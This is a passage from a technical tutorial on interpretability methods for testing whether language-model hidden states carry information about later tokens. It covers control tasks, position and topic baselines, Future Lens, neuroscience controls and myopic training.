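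Li and colleagues found a different problem. If a control task measured only the probe's memory, its score should not depend on the model. They compared the trained GPT-2 with the version whose weights they had reset, using a linear probe, a multilayer probe and a method called prompting. For prompting, they trained a set of 200 artificial tokens to go in front of the input and took the label from GPT-2's own next-token prediction. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

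| Probe | Real task, trained model | Control task, trained model | Real task, random model | Control task, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

The control score fell from the trained model to the random one by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the multilayer probe and 67 for prompting, so it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Selectivity and the random-model baseline also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model (19.80, against 40.81 for the linear probe), which suggests that it memorises the most. On the random model, it barely beats always guessing the most common label, which scores 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control, so by that test it learns the least on its own.

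In Hewitt and Liang's results, memorising was easier on the untrained version of ELMo than on the trained one, the opposite of the result for GPT-2. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives a control score of 65.2% for ELMo's second layer and 75.7% for the version with untrained layers. A likely reason for the difference between ELMo and GPT-2 is, again, that Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word embeddings and Li and colleagues did not.

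Selectivity is still useful for choosing between two probes with about the same accuracy on the same hidden states. It is a poor basis for comparing models, and it doesn't measure what share of a probe's score comes from memorisation. For claims about later output, the embedding-only probe is the better control, because it is trained on the real target and so directly measures how well the current token alone predicts it. This comparison doesn't need to penalise memorisation, since both probes can memorise.

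### When a control task does not apply

A control task is pointless if the training and test sets share no word types, because the control probe cannot predict random labels for new words and can only score at chance. Datta and colleagues left out the control task for this reason. They add that their probe was a single linear layer, which has little capacity to memorise, and that nobody can work out a word's letters from its token number alone. Their argument addresses memorisation by the probe, but it does not show that the model's layers computed the letter count, which may already be in the token's embedding.

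Subtracting the control score can be misleading on such a split if the scoring rule allows negative scores. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained probes to predict statistics of short word sequences from the hidden states of two Pythia models. It measured success by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. The sequences in the test set were all new, and the control score was negative throughout, so selectivity was higher than the probe's own score. For example, if a probe scores 0.60 and its control scores −0.15, the selectivity is 0.75, although the probe has decoded nothing extra.

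The same study found negative selectivity throughout training for two properties of a word's place in the sentence structure. These properties depend more on context than on the word itself, so the arbitrary word-to-label table was easier to learn than the real task. Even for these properties, selectivity rose steadily during training.

A control task based on the current token also fails if that token never changes, as when the probe is always applied at a line break or at the end of a chat prompt that always closes with the same marker. Every example would receive the same control label, and any probe would score 100%. The researcher then has to assign the random labels according to something that does vary, such as the last word before the line break.

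Shuffling the real labels across examples is a simpler control that works in almost any setting. It can reveal faults in the procedure, such as overlap between training and test data, but not whether the probe has memorized a word-to-label table, because shuffling destroys that table too. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), which examines probes that predict a model's final answer during its written reasoning, recommends a label shuffle together with a position control and thresholds fixed in advance. It also recommends planting an artificial signal in the data to find out whether a probe could have detected a real one. The same test applies to control predictors, because a badly trained control makes the real probe look good.

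### Position in the text

Hidden states usually carry some information about position in the text, and a probe can use it whenever the target is more common at some positions than at others. The choice of examples can create such a difference. Suppose someone wants to predict plot twists 20 tokens ahead and takes positive examples from 20 tokens before each twist, but negative examples from anywhere in the stories. Twists tend to come late, so a probe could do well by detecting that the story is well under way. Researchers should pair each positive example with a negative one from about the same position in another story.

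The simplest control is a predictor whose only input is the token's position. It should be flexible enough to learn a separate rate of the target for each stretch of text, because a linear function of position can't capture a target that is most common in the middle of the text.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) built its position controls from relabelled data instead. Chain-of-thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The researchers had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer each of 9,120 questions from 25 tasks twice, once with reasoning and once directly. They then copied the hidden states from the reasoning, one token at a time, into the last prompt position of the direct run. They labelled a copied state "recovering" if the direct run then gave the correct answer and "failed"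 if it did not. On average across tasks, 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

For each task, they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the copied state. The probe's target is therefore the later output of the patched run, not the output of the reasoning that the state came from. They kept all states from one question in the same fold. The mean AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

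States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could succeed by estimating the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas relabelled the data in two ways and trained a new set of probes on each. The following invented example has four questions, A to D, and two positions, with 1 for a recovering state and 0 for a failed one:

| Labels | Position 10 (A, B, C, D) | Position 80 (A, B, C, D) |
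|---|---|---|
| Real | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Origin control | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Within-position shuffle | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The origin control gives all states at a position the same random label. It keeps the overall share of recovering states (four of eight here) but removes the real trend, since late positions are now as likely to have the label 1 as early ones. It also removes any connection between the labels and the content of the question. A probe can succeed only by identifying each position and memorising its label, so this is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words.

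The within-position shuffle swaps the real labels among states at the same position. Position 10 still has three recovering states out of four and position 80 still has one, so the real trend across positions is unchanged. The shuffle removes the information about which question's state recovers. A probe trained on these labels can learn only how common recovery is at each position.

The results, averaged over the 25 tasks, were:

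| Model | Real probe | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin scores show that a linear probe can recover a fair amount about position from these states. The within-position scores are close to 0.5, so the real trend is of little use to a probe. On LLaMA's Boolean logic task, for example, the origin control reached 0.609 but the within-position control only 0.508. The trend was more useful on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the within-position control scored higher than the origin control (0.574 versus 0.554).

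Within-position selectivity is the more informative of the two. If the real probe had used only the position, it would have scored about the same as its within-position control. The real probe scored higher for all 50 combinations of task and model, although the margin was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about causal judgements, where the probe was close to chance. The control probes used the same regularisation as the real probes instead of having it tuned for them. That might lower their scores slightly, but hardly by enough to explain an average difference of more than 0.26.

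A positive difference shows that the probe can separate recovering from failed states at the same position, but question difficulty could again explain it. In the invented example, question B recovers at both positions, so a probe that only detects easy questions would beat the within-position control. The shuffle also doesn't control for the current token, so if states at digits recover more often than states at commas, a probe can use that difference.

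To control for the question, a researcher could shuffle labels among neighbouring positions within each question, which would preserve the question's success rate and, approximately, the trend over positions. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared states within questions in another way. They averaged each question's recovering states and its failed states separately, and rotated the direct prompt's last hidden state towards one of the averages. LLaMA then answered 80% of questions correctly with the recovering average and 9% with the failed one, while Qwen answered 82% and 16% correctly. Question difficulty can't explain these differences, because both averages come from the same reasoning. But a large difference was to be expected, because the labels themselves came from a very similar intervention on the same question. The recovering states may also have come from earlier positions on average.

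The probes partly carried over to other tasks. When trained on one task and tested on another, they had a mean AUROC of 0.66 for LLaMA and 0.63 for Qwen, while the within-position control probes reached only 0.52 and 0.51. A shared position trend therefore explains little of the transfer. The origin control can't be used here, because the random labels for positions in one task are unrelated to those in another.

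Another way to test for this confound is to change the text while keeping the position fixed. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained probes on transformers that process nested brackets, including one probe that identified the most recent bracket still open. When the researchers changed a bracket's type, the probe's prediction at that point matched the altered sequence 100% of the time and the original 0%. The position was the same in both versions, so it could not have caused the change.

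### Length and distance to the end

Two tokens equally far from the start of their texts can be at very different distances from the end. In the bracket sequences, next-token accuracy rose from 25% to 77% towards the end, because the closing brackets become easier to predict. A probe for later tokens may improve near the end of a text for the same reason, even if the model does no more to prepare for those tokens. Researchers should therefore report the probe's accuracy by distance from both the start and the end, next to a control's accuracy at the same distances.

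The length of the prompt is known before the model writes anything, so it is easy to control for. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested whether a probe can predict if the code a model is about to write will pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. After the researchers removed the part of each hidden-state dimension that prompt length could predict linearly, a probe on the remainder still reached 0.842. Non-linear predictors based on length did no better than the simple one. So prompt length explains little of the result, but other signs of an easy or hard problem may explain more.

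Answer length is harder to deal with, because it often correlates strongly with the target. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that response length often detects hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) as well as or better than more sophisticated methods. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate of one model on one dataset rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest. But length did not account for the performance of every detection method in that study.

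Both studies measured the length of finished responses, which isn't available to a probe at the start of an answer. But Dong and colleagues' probes could predict the length of an answer from the prompt, so a probe for hallucinations may be predicting length instead. A researcher can test for this by comparing only answers of similar final length, or by adding the final length to the control predictor. Adding it makes the test severe, because the control then includes the actual length, which can only be estimated from the hidden state. A probe that fails to beat this control may still be a useful forecast.

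Taking all hidden states after the same number of tokens removes differences in how much the model has written so far. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) did this when predicting whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. After eight tokens, a control that combined prefix length with the model's uncertainty about the next token reached an AUROC of 0.59, more than 0.21 below the probe's. That makes a simple length effect unlikely, but question difficulty could still explain the result. The study attributes long reasoning mostly to hard questions.

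*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also predicts whether an answer will be correct, using a baseline that includes the answer's length and the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Once the baseline also included question difficulty, the hidden states from early in the reasoning added little in comparisons across questions. They could still separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

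## Ruling out local statistics and topics that simply persist

A probe that beats the controls for the current token and its position must be using other information from the text so far. It may still not be detecting any preparation by the model, because earlier text predicts later text in two ways. Some words come in fixed sequences, such as "New York". Topics persist for much longer. A page about cosmology will probably still be about cosmology fifty words later, so a probe that detects the topic can predict some of the later vocabulary.

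### How a lasting topic can look like foresight

Suppose every sentence of a text is about either money or the weather. Both are equally common, and each new sentence has a 10% chance of changing the subject. A probe that recognises only the current subject can predict later ones by assuming that nothing changes. The subject $n$ sentences later is the same with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.8^n\right)$$

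which is 90% for the next sentence, 82% for the one after, 70% at four sentences and 58% at eight. The accuracy starts high and falls smoothly towards chance. A model that planned a few sentences ahead could produce much the same curve. So a decline in accuracy with distance, which Ma and Rui also found in ordinary text, does not reveal a planning horizon by itself.

The simplest control is to predict that whatever is true now will still be true later, which weather forecasters call a persistence forecast. If a probe predicts the tone or type of a later passage, the control receives the tone or type of the current passage and learns from the training texts how often it changes.

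### Future Lens and the token beyond the next

Fixed sequences need other baselines, and *Future Lens* shows how much depends on them. The study, from 2023, tested whether a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, reveals tokens beyond the next one. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". The researchers took the hidden state at "in" and tried to recover "York", the token one beyond the next. They used four methods:

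- **Direct linear probe:** a linear probe predicts the later token from the hidden state, choosing among all 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary.
- **Linear probe through a later state:** a linear map predicts the last-layer hidden state at the later position, and GPT-J's own output layer turns it into a token.
- **Fixed prompt:** GPT-J reads a generic phrase, such as a request to hear more about something. The researchers replace the hidden state at the end of the phrase with the saved one, at the same layer, and see what GPT-J predicts.
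- **Learned prompt:** this works like the fixed prompt, but ten artificial tokens replace the phrase. The researchers trained these tokens separately for each layer, so that the patched run would match GPT-J's original predictions.

The table gives the best accuracy of each method in *Future Lens*, in per cent:

| Method | Next token | One beyond | Two beyond | Three beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
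| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear, through a later state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear, direct | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

For the token after next, the researchers compared these results with a bigram model, which predicts from counts of token pairs. The counts came from 900,000 documents in the Pile, GPT-J's training data. The bigram model reached 20.1% accuracy, less than half that of the learned prompt.

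This comparison favors the learned prompt because both prompt methods receive more than the hidden state. To predict the token after next, the patched run also receives the next token, so GPT-J has to produce "York" from the hidden state at "in" and the word "New". For the token three beyond the next, it receives three tokens of the original continuation. That probably explains why the learned prompt does about as well at this distance as at the shortest one, and why the fixed prompt does better the further ahead it predicts. The linear methods receive only the hidden state, and their accuracy falls by almost half over the same distance.

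The transplanted state does seem to contribute something, because the learned prompt is most accurate with states from the middle layers, even though the token in between is the same whichever layer the state comes from. To measure how much it contributes, a researcher could train another set of ten tokens with hidden states from unrelated texts, while still supplying "New", and compare the two accuracies.

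The linear methods are fairer to compare with the bigram model, and the better one leads it by 9 percentage points instead of 28. Even this lead is uncertain. Each figure in the table is the best of 28 layers, which slightly favours the probes, but the direct probe had over 200 million weights and only 100,000 training examples, so it might have done better with more data.

The choice of test tokens matters too. The bigram score is comparable only if it is measured on the same filtered contexts, where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. Some targets probably also follow almost automatically from the token before them, since about 18% of the tokens one beyond the next were lower-case pieces with no space in front, such as "itability", which usually complete a word.

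Multi-token names, such as "New York City", don't account for the result. The learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% on them at the three distances, slightly below its overall accuracy. But names are a small share of fixed sequences, which also include idioms, word endings and standard legal phrases, so these scores don't show whether fixed sequences in general account for the result.

### What a bigram baseline leaves open

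A bigram model estimates the probability that token $w$ follows token $v$ from counts $C$ in a large collection of text:

$$\hat{p}(w \mid v) = \frac{C(v,w)}{C(v)}$$

There are two ways to use such counts for a token two places ahead. The bigram model can predict "York" from "New", or it can predict "York" from "in" alone, using counts of the tokens that come two places later. The researchers do not specify which version scored 20.1%, but this matters. The hidden state at "in" has to contain information about "New", because GPT-J is about to write it. A probe can then learn that "York" goes with "New", just as the probe on the counting model learned that 16 goes with 6. A bigram model that uses only "in" does not control for this.

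Even a bigram model that sees "New" knows nothing about the words before it. Three stronger baselines would fill most of the gap:

| Baseline | What it uses | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Longer n-gram model | The last two to four tokens | Idioms, long words and standard phrases |
| Cache | Word counts from the last few hundred tokens | Names and technical terms that recur |
| Small language model with a short window | For example, the last ten tokens | Grammar and meaning in sequences that the counts do not cover |

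An n-gram model works like a bigram model but uses a longer sequence. A 5-gram model looks up the last four tokens, so it can complete much of a software licence, for example. Many four-token sequences never occur in the counts, and for these the model falls back on shorter ones. The counts should ideally come from the tested model's own output. The targets in *Future Lens* were GPT-J's greedy continuations, whose common phrases may differ from those in the human text of the Pile.

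A cache raises the probability of words that have occurred recently. If word $w$ occurs $c(w)$ times in the last $K$ tokens, its probability is

$$\hat{p}(w) = \lambda\,\frac{c(w)}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{p}_{n\text{-gram}}(w)$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on the training data. Suppose "Banach", a mathematician's name, makes up 6 of the last 200 tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The cache contributes $0.2 \times 0.03 = 0.006$. If the n-gram model alone gives the word a probability of one in a million, the cache makes it about 6,000 times more likely. This works almost as well for a token thirty places ahead as for the next one, so a cache is especially useful at long horizons.

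A cache can't predict related words that have not yet appeared, such as "telescope" on a page about galaxies. To predict these, a researcher can average the static vectors of the last few hundred tokens and train a control predictor on the average, which roughly captures the passage's topic but not its word order.

Unlike an n-gram model, a small language model with a short window can generalise to new sequences, but the length of the window makes a large difference. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) asked fifty people to guess each next word of a podcast transcript, then compared how predictable each word was for these people and for GPT-2, an early language model. The correlation was 0.46 when GPT-2 was given two words of context and levelled off at 0.79 at about 100 words. A two-word window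 is therefore a reasonable control for fixed phrases but misses much of what makes text predictable. A researcher can lengthen the window gradually and report how much of the probe's lead remains at each length.

### Joining sentences from different documents

A researcher can remove the topic from the text instead of modelling it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) did this to find out how long a feature's signal lasts after it activates. The paper used sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Gemma-2-2B.

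The projection $p_j^{(t)} = d_j \cdot h^{(t)}$ measures how strongly the hidden state at token $t$ points along the direction $d_j$ of feature $j$. The persistence of the feature after $\tau$ further tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid \text{active at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j^{(t)} \mid \text{active at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}$$

Persistence is the fraction of a feature's initial rise above its average that remains later. For example, if the average projection is 2, the projection when the feature becomes active is 10, and the projection sixteen tokens later is 5.2, the persistence is $(5.2 - 2)/(10 - 2) = 3.2/8 = 0.4$.

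For the control, Luo and colleagues took intact sentences from different documents in the Pile and joined them into new texts, never placing two sentences from the same document next to each other. The control preserves fixed phrases, grammar and links between words within each sentence, but removes what normally connects sentences, such as the topic, the style and the people mentioned.

The signal faded much faster in the shuffled texts. Luo and colleagues fitted a power law, $R(\tau) \propto \tau^{-\beta}$, to the median persistence. The exponent $\beta$ was about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled ones. With exponents of 0.32 and 0.9, the fitted curves give these shares of the persistence at one token:

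| Distance | Natural documents | Shuffled documents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 64% | 29% |
| 16 tokens | 41% | 8% |
| 64 tokens | 26% | 2% |

In natural documents, the measured persistence was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest distance tested, while in shuffled ones it fell to approximately zero well before that. Most of the long-lasting signal therefore depends on the document's continuity. A feature that is active now can "predict" related words hundreds of tokens later simply because the document is still about the same subject.

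Luo and colleagues also tested whether past feature activity helps reconstruct a later hidden state. Past activity removed at most 0.89% of the autoencoder's error, at a distance of one token, and less at greater distances. Past activity from shuffled texts gave no improvement. This second control is harsher than the first because the hidden states to be reconstructed still came from natural documents, while the past activity came from unrelated text, so even the link between adjacent words was gone. The result shows that the gain depends on the real context, but not whether it comes from fixed phrases or lasting topics.

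In their new kind of autoencoder, each feature has a running state that mixes its previous value with its current activity. Training sets a coefficient $\lambda_j$ for how much of the previous value each feature keeps. Most features kept little. A feature for the phrase "all of", for instance, had a coefficient of about 0.00001. The slowest features tended to follow broad subjects, and one for cosmology in Gemma had a coefficient of 0.918. Even at that value, the state loses half its strength in about eight tokens unless the feature becomes active again. The text, or what the model retains from it, must therefore repeatedly reactivate any feature that stays strong over hundreds of tokens.

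These slow features could serve as a control for topic. When Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects, a linear probe on a small set of the slowest features identified the current subject almost as well as a probe on features chosen using the subject labels. If a probe for later output predicts no better than one trained on the slow features alone, it may be detecting only the subject. However, a plan for the end of a paragraph would also have to last for many tokens and might appear in the same features, so a feature's slowness doesn't show whether it concerns the past, the future or both.

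Shuffling can also test a probe that predicts the model's own output. A researcher would keep the last sentence of each prompt, replace the earlier sentences with ones from other documents, and have the model write a new continuation for the probe to predict. If the probe beats a short-window control by as much as it does with the original prompts, a topic carried over from the earlier sentences does not explain its advantage. A smaller advantage is harder to interpret, since the model may also plan less when its prompt makes no sense.

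A less drastic alternative is to hold the topic constant. The researcher takes two words from the same document, one eight tokens ahead and the other two hundred, and tests whether the probe can identify the nearer one. A probe that detects only the document's topic will be right about half the time. Word frequency and grammar can still reveal the answer, so the researcher should roughly match the two words on frequency and part of speech, and run the short-window control on the same test.

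### The dispute over brain activity before a word

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they look for predictions in the brain. Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in nine people with epilepsy as they listened to the podcast. They represented each word by a static vector from GloVe, which learns vectors from how often words occur together. They used linear regression to predict the brain signal from this vector at various times before and after the word began.

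The predictions were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word, and Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain was already representing it. They also reported that the signal before a word matched GPT-2's guess even when the guess was wrong. The regression predicts earlier brain activity from a later word, the reverse of what a probe does, but any association between the earlier activity and the later word can improve either method's predictions.

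Since neighbouring words are related, the regression might have detected the brain's response to the previous word. Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways:

- They removed the information about the previous word from each word's vector.
- They replaced the GloVe vectors with random ones, so that similar words no longer had similar vectors, and removed word pairs that occurred repeatedly in the podcast.
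- They compared a regression on the previous word alone with one on both the previous and the upcoming word.

The early signal remained after the first two controls, and adding the upcoming word improved the third regression. In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) went further and removed the influence of the eight preceding words, about two seconds of speech. They used the podcast recordings and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The MEG data came from three people, each recorded for about ten hours while listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. The early signal was largely unchanged. Keeping only the first occurrence of each word pair reduced it slightly.

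Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* that these controls are not enough. They first reproduced two supposed signs of prediction in the Sherlock Holmes recordings. The brain signal before a word was related to that word, and the relation was stronger for words that a language model could easily predict. They then ran the same analysis on two systems that cannot predict anything, the sequence of static word vectors and the sound of the speech, and found both signs in each.

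If "Sherlock" often comes before "Holmes", a regression can learn which sounds tend to precede "Holmes", even though the sound recorded before the word contains no expectation of it. This relation is also likely to be stronger for predictable words, because they are the most closely tied to what came before.

Schönmann and colleagues then applied the earlier corrections to the sound. The effect remained after they removed repeated word pairs, and also after they removed from each word's vector everything that the previous word's vector could predict linearly. After this second correction, the vectors could no longer predict one another, but they could still predict the earlier sound. The vector for "Holmes" had lost its linear relation to the vector for "Sherlock", but it still identified the word "Holmes", so the regression could relearn which sounds came before it. The same happened with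 the podcast from the original study.

A second set of MEG recordings, in which 27 people heard computer-generated speech, gives the explanation some support. The stronger relation for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain signal. Schönmann and colleagues take this match as evidence that the stimulus drives the effect. They acknowledge that these recordings also contained much less data per person, which could explain the missing effect in the brain.

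GPT-2's wrong guesses don't settle the dispute either. GPT-2 derives its guesses from the preceding words, so even a wrong guess is related to them. A brain that responded only to those words could therefore produce a signal that matches the guess.

Azizpour and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of the study, dispute part of its explanation, arguing that similarity between neighbouring word vectors can't cause the early signal because the signal remained after that similarity was removed. The results for sound weaken this argument, since an effect remained there too after the same kind of correction. They also acknowledge that fully removing the regularities of natural speech remains difficult.

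Still, they reached a similar conclusion about prediction with a different test. They trained the regression on brain activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began, when the word's representation was strongest, and tested it on activity before the word. If the brain had activated the same representation early, the regression should have worked on that earlier activity too. It worked only shortly before the word, so early activation could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the early signal. When they removed what the earlier activity shared with the later activity, this overlap disappeared but the rest of the early signal remained.

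They also added the next word's vector to a regression that already had the current word's. This did not improve the fit until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, by which time the next word had usually started. Adding previous words' vectors improved the fit straight away. These results suggest that the brain retains words it has heard, but give no evidence that it activates specific words in advance. They do not rule out other forms of prediction, such as predicting a sentence's general meaning. Schönmann and colleagues stress that other evidence supports prediction in human language processing.

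### Testing a system that cannot predict

The same test works for language models. A researcher can replace the hidden states with a representation of the text that involves no prediction, and see whether the probe still succeeds. The procedure is as follows:

1. Represent each prefix by the static vectors of its last few tokens, in order, together with an average over the last few hundred.
2. Train a matched control on this representation.
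3. Compare it with the original probe at every horizon, separately for easy and hard targets.

If the control scores as well as the original probe, the result is not evidence that the model prepares its output, though the model may still do so. If the original probe scores clearly higher, the hidden states it reads provide information that the control's representation does not. That information could reflect preparation or just a better summary of the context.

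Goldstein and colleagues made one such comparison by joining the GloVe vectors of the ten preceding words and compressing the result to 50 numbers, the same size as their compressed GPT-2 vectors. The joined vectors predicted earlier brain activity better than the current word's vector alone, but worse than GPT-2's. Compression may have hurt the joined vectors more, because they combined ten separate word vectors. In a test of hidden states, it would be better to give both probes their full inputs and tune the regularisation of each.

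Step 3 separates easy from hard targets because a stronger effect on easy ones can be misleading. In *Future Lens*, the learned prompt's accuracy for the token after next was 26% when GPT-J's confidence was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%. But the static vectors and the speech sounds also gave better results for predictable words, so this pattern alone doesn't show anticipation. The relevant test is whether the probe's lead over the control grows with confidence.

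The results for speech are also a reason not to rely on subtraction, which means removing from each hidden state everything that the last token's vector predicts linearly and treating the probe's remaining accuracy as preparation. What remains can still identify the last token non-linearly, and a probe may relearn the same word pairs from it. Giving the control predictor the last token directly avoids this problem.

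Schönmann and colleagues suggest using the predictability of the stimulus as a threshold that the brain signal has to exceed. For a language model, the threshold has to come from a limited representation of the text, since no probe can beat a prediction made from the full prefix. A probe can exceed a threshold based on the last ten tokens and an average of the earlier ones, and this would show that fixed phrases and a rough sense of the topic are not enough to explain its success.

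## Telling preparation for later tokens from by-products of predicting the next one

If a probe beats the controls for recent tokens and topic, the hidden states contain information that a simple summary of the text lacks. But the model may have computed that information only to predict the next token. For instance, the counting model needs the current number to write the next one, and a probe can derive later numbers from that same current number.

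### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a hidden state may be useful for later tokens:

- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something that does not help with the next token because it is likely to help later. For example, it might add up a list of numbers while still reading the list, before any question about the total.
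- **Breadcrumbs:** whatever helps with the next token also happens to help later. A model that recognises a text as French needs this for the next word, and it will need it for all the following ones too.

The tokens that *Future Lens* recovered from GPT-J could have either origin.

Pre-caching is possible because attention lets each position read the hidden states of earlier positions, and ordinary training rewards it. During training, the model reads a finished text and predicts the next token at every position. The loss $\ell_j$ measures its error at position $j$, and the gradient gives the change in each weight that would reduce the total loss. The model uses the same weights $\theta$ everywhere, but it helps to imagine a separate copy $\theta_i$ at each position. The gradient is then

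$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$ itself. The terms with $j > i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ for the benefit of later predictions, so these are the ones that encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues remove them in what they call myopic training:

1. Run the model forward as usual, so that every position can read the earlier hidden states.
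2. Compute the loss at each position.
3. When computing the gradient, treat all earlier hidden states as fixed numbers. The loss at position 9 can then change how position 9 reads the hidden state at position 4, but not how position 4 produced it.
4. Update the shared weights with the remaining terms.

The researcher then compares the model's held-out loss with that of an ordinary model of the same design trained on the same data. Both models can use breadcrumbs, but only the ordinary one learns to produce hidden states for later use. If breadcrumbs were enough, their losses would be equal. The difference in loss, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching improves the predictions.

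A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular model may still pre-cache. To test whether one does, Wu and colleagues freeze the model and train a second one that reads the frozen model's earlier hidden states and predicts only the next token. If the second model does much better, the first must be giving up a lot of next-token accuracy to prepare for later tokens.

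### How much worse myopic models do

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position $n$, a small transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch that is on with probability $p$. If the switch is off, the correct output is $x_n$. If it is on, the correct output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

which depends only on the ten previous numbers. The sine of the current number never helps at the current position. But if every position computes its own sine in the first layer, the second layer only has to add up ten stored values. Otherwise, it has to compute ten sines at once, which is hard for a network of this size.

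The table gives the errors, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26:

| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models learned little or nothing about the sums. The ordinary models learned them even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of the sines are never needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). Linear probes also recovered the current number's sine from the output of the ordinary models' first layer. The probes could not have computed it themselves, because a random number and the sine of ten times that number have almost no linear relation.

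The difference was much smaller for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design from scratch on 4.6 million short texts, each cut to 64 tokens:

| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Next-token specialist that reads the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| Model that sees only the current token | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 1.93 of that, or 94%. The specialist improves on the ordinary model by only 0.02, so the ordinary model gives up very little to prepare for later tokens. At this size, breadcrumbs seem to account for most of the benefit of context. However, the remaining gap of 0.12 makes the myopic model's perplexity, the exponential of the loss, about 13% higher than the ordinary model's. Texts of 64 tokens also leave little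 room for long-range preparation.

Wu and colleagues then trained eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. They started from ordinary pretrained models because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. The measured gap could therefore be too small, if some pre-caching survived the myopic training, or too large, if the models needed more time to adapt to it. The trend suggests that today's much larger models pre-cache more, but we can't tell from it how much more.

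The task matters as well as the size. Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 design to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros are trivial to predict, so a model that pre-caches can use those positions to work on the product. The ordinary model did better with more padding and got 99% of the hardest products right. The myopic model's accuracy on the same products fell from 39% to 5%, perhaps partly because longer inputs make it harder to find the relevant digits.

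Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap than 0.12 in tiny four-layer models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Part of the gap may come from where they cut the gradient. Wu and colleagues fix the earlier hidden states but still train the weights applied to them. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut one step later, after those weights have converted the hidden states into the form that attention uses. If the cut is there, the weights get no training signal from their use on earlier positions, so the myopic model would also be worse at following breadcrumbs.

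Pre-caching also differs from planning. A stored sine helps the model compute a later output but does not represent that output. A model can also plan without pre-caching. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, guessing that *accountant* is coming helps the model predict the next token, "an", so even myopic training rewards the guess. A small myopia gap is therefore no evidence against planning in their sense.

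### Features that seem useless for the next token

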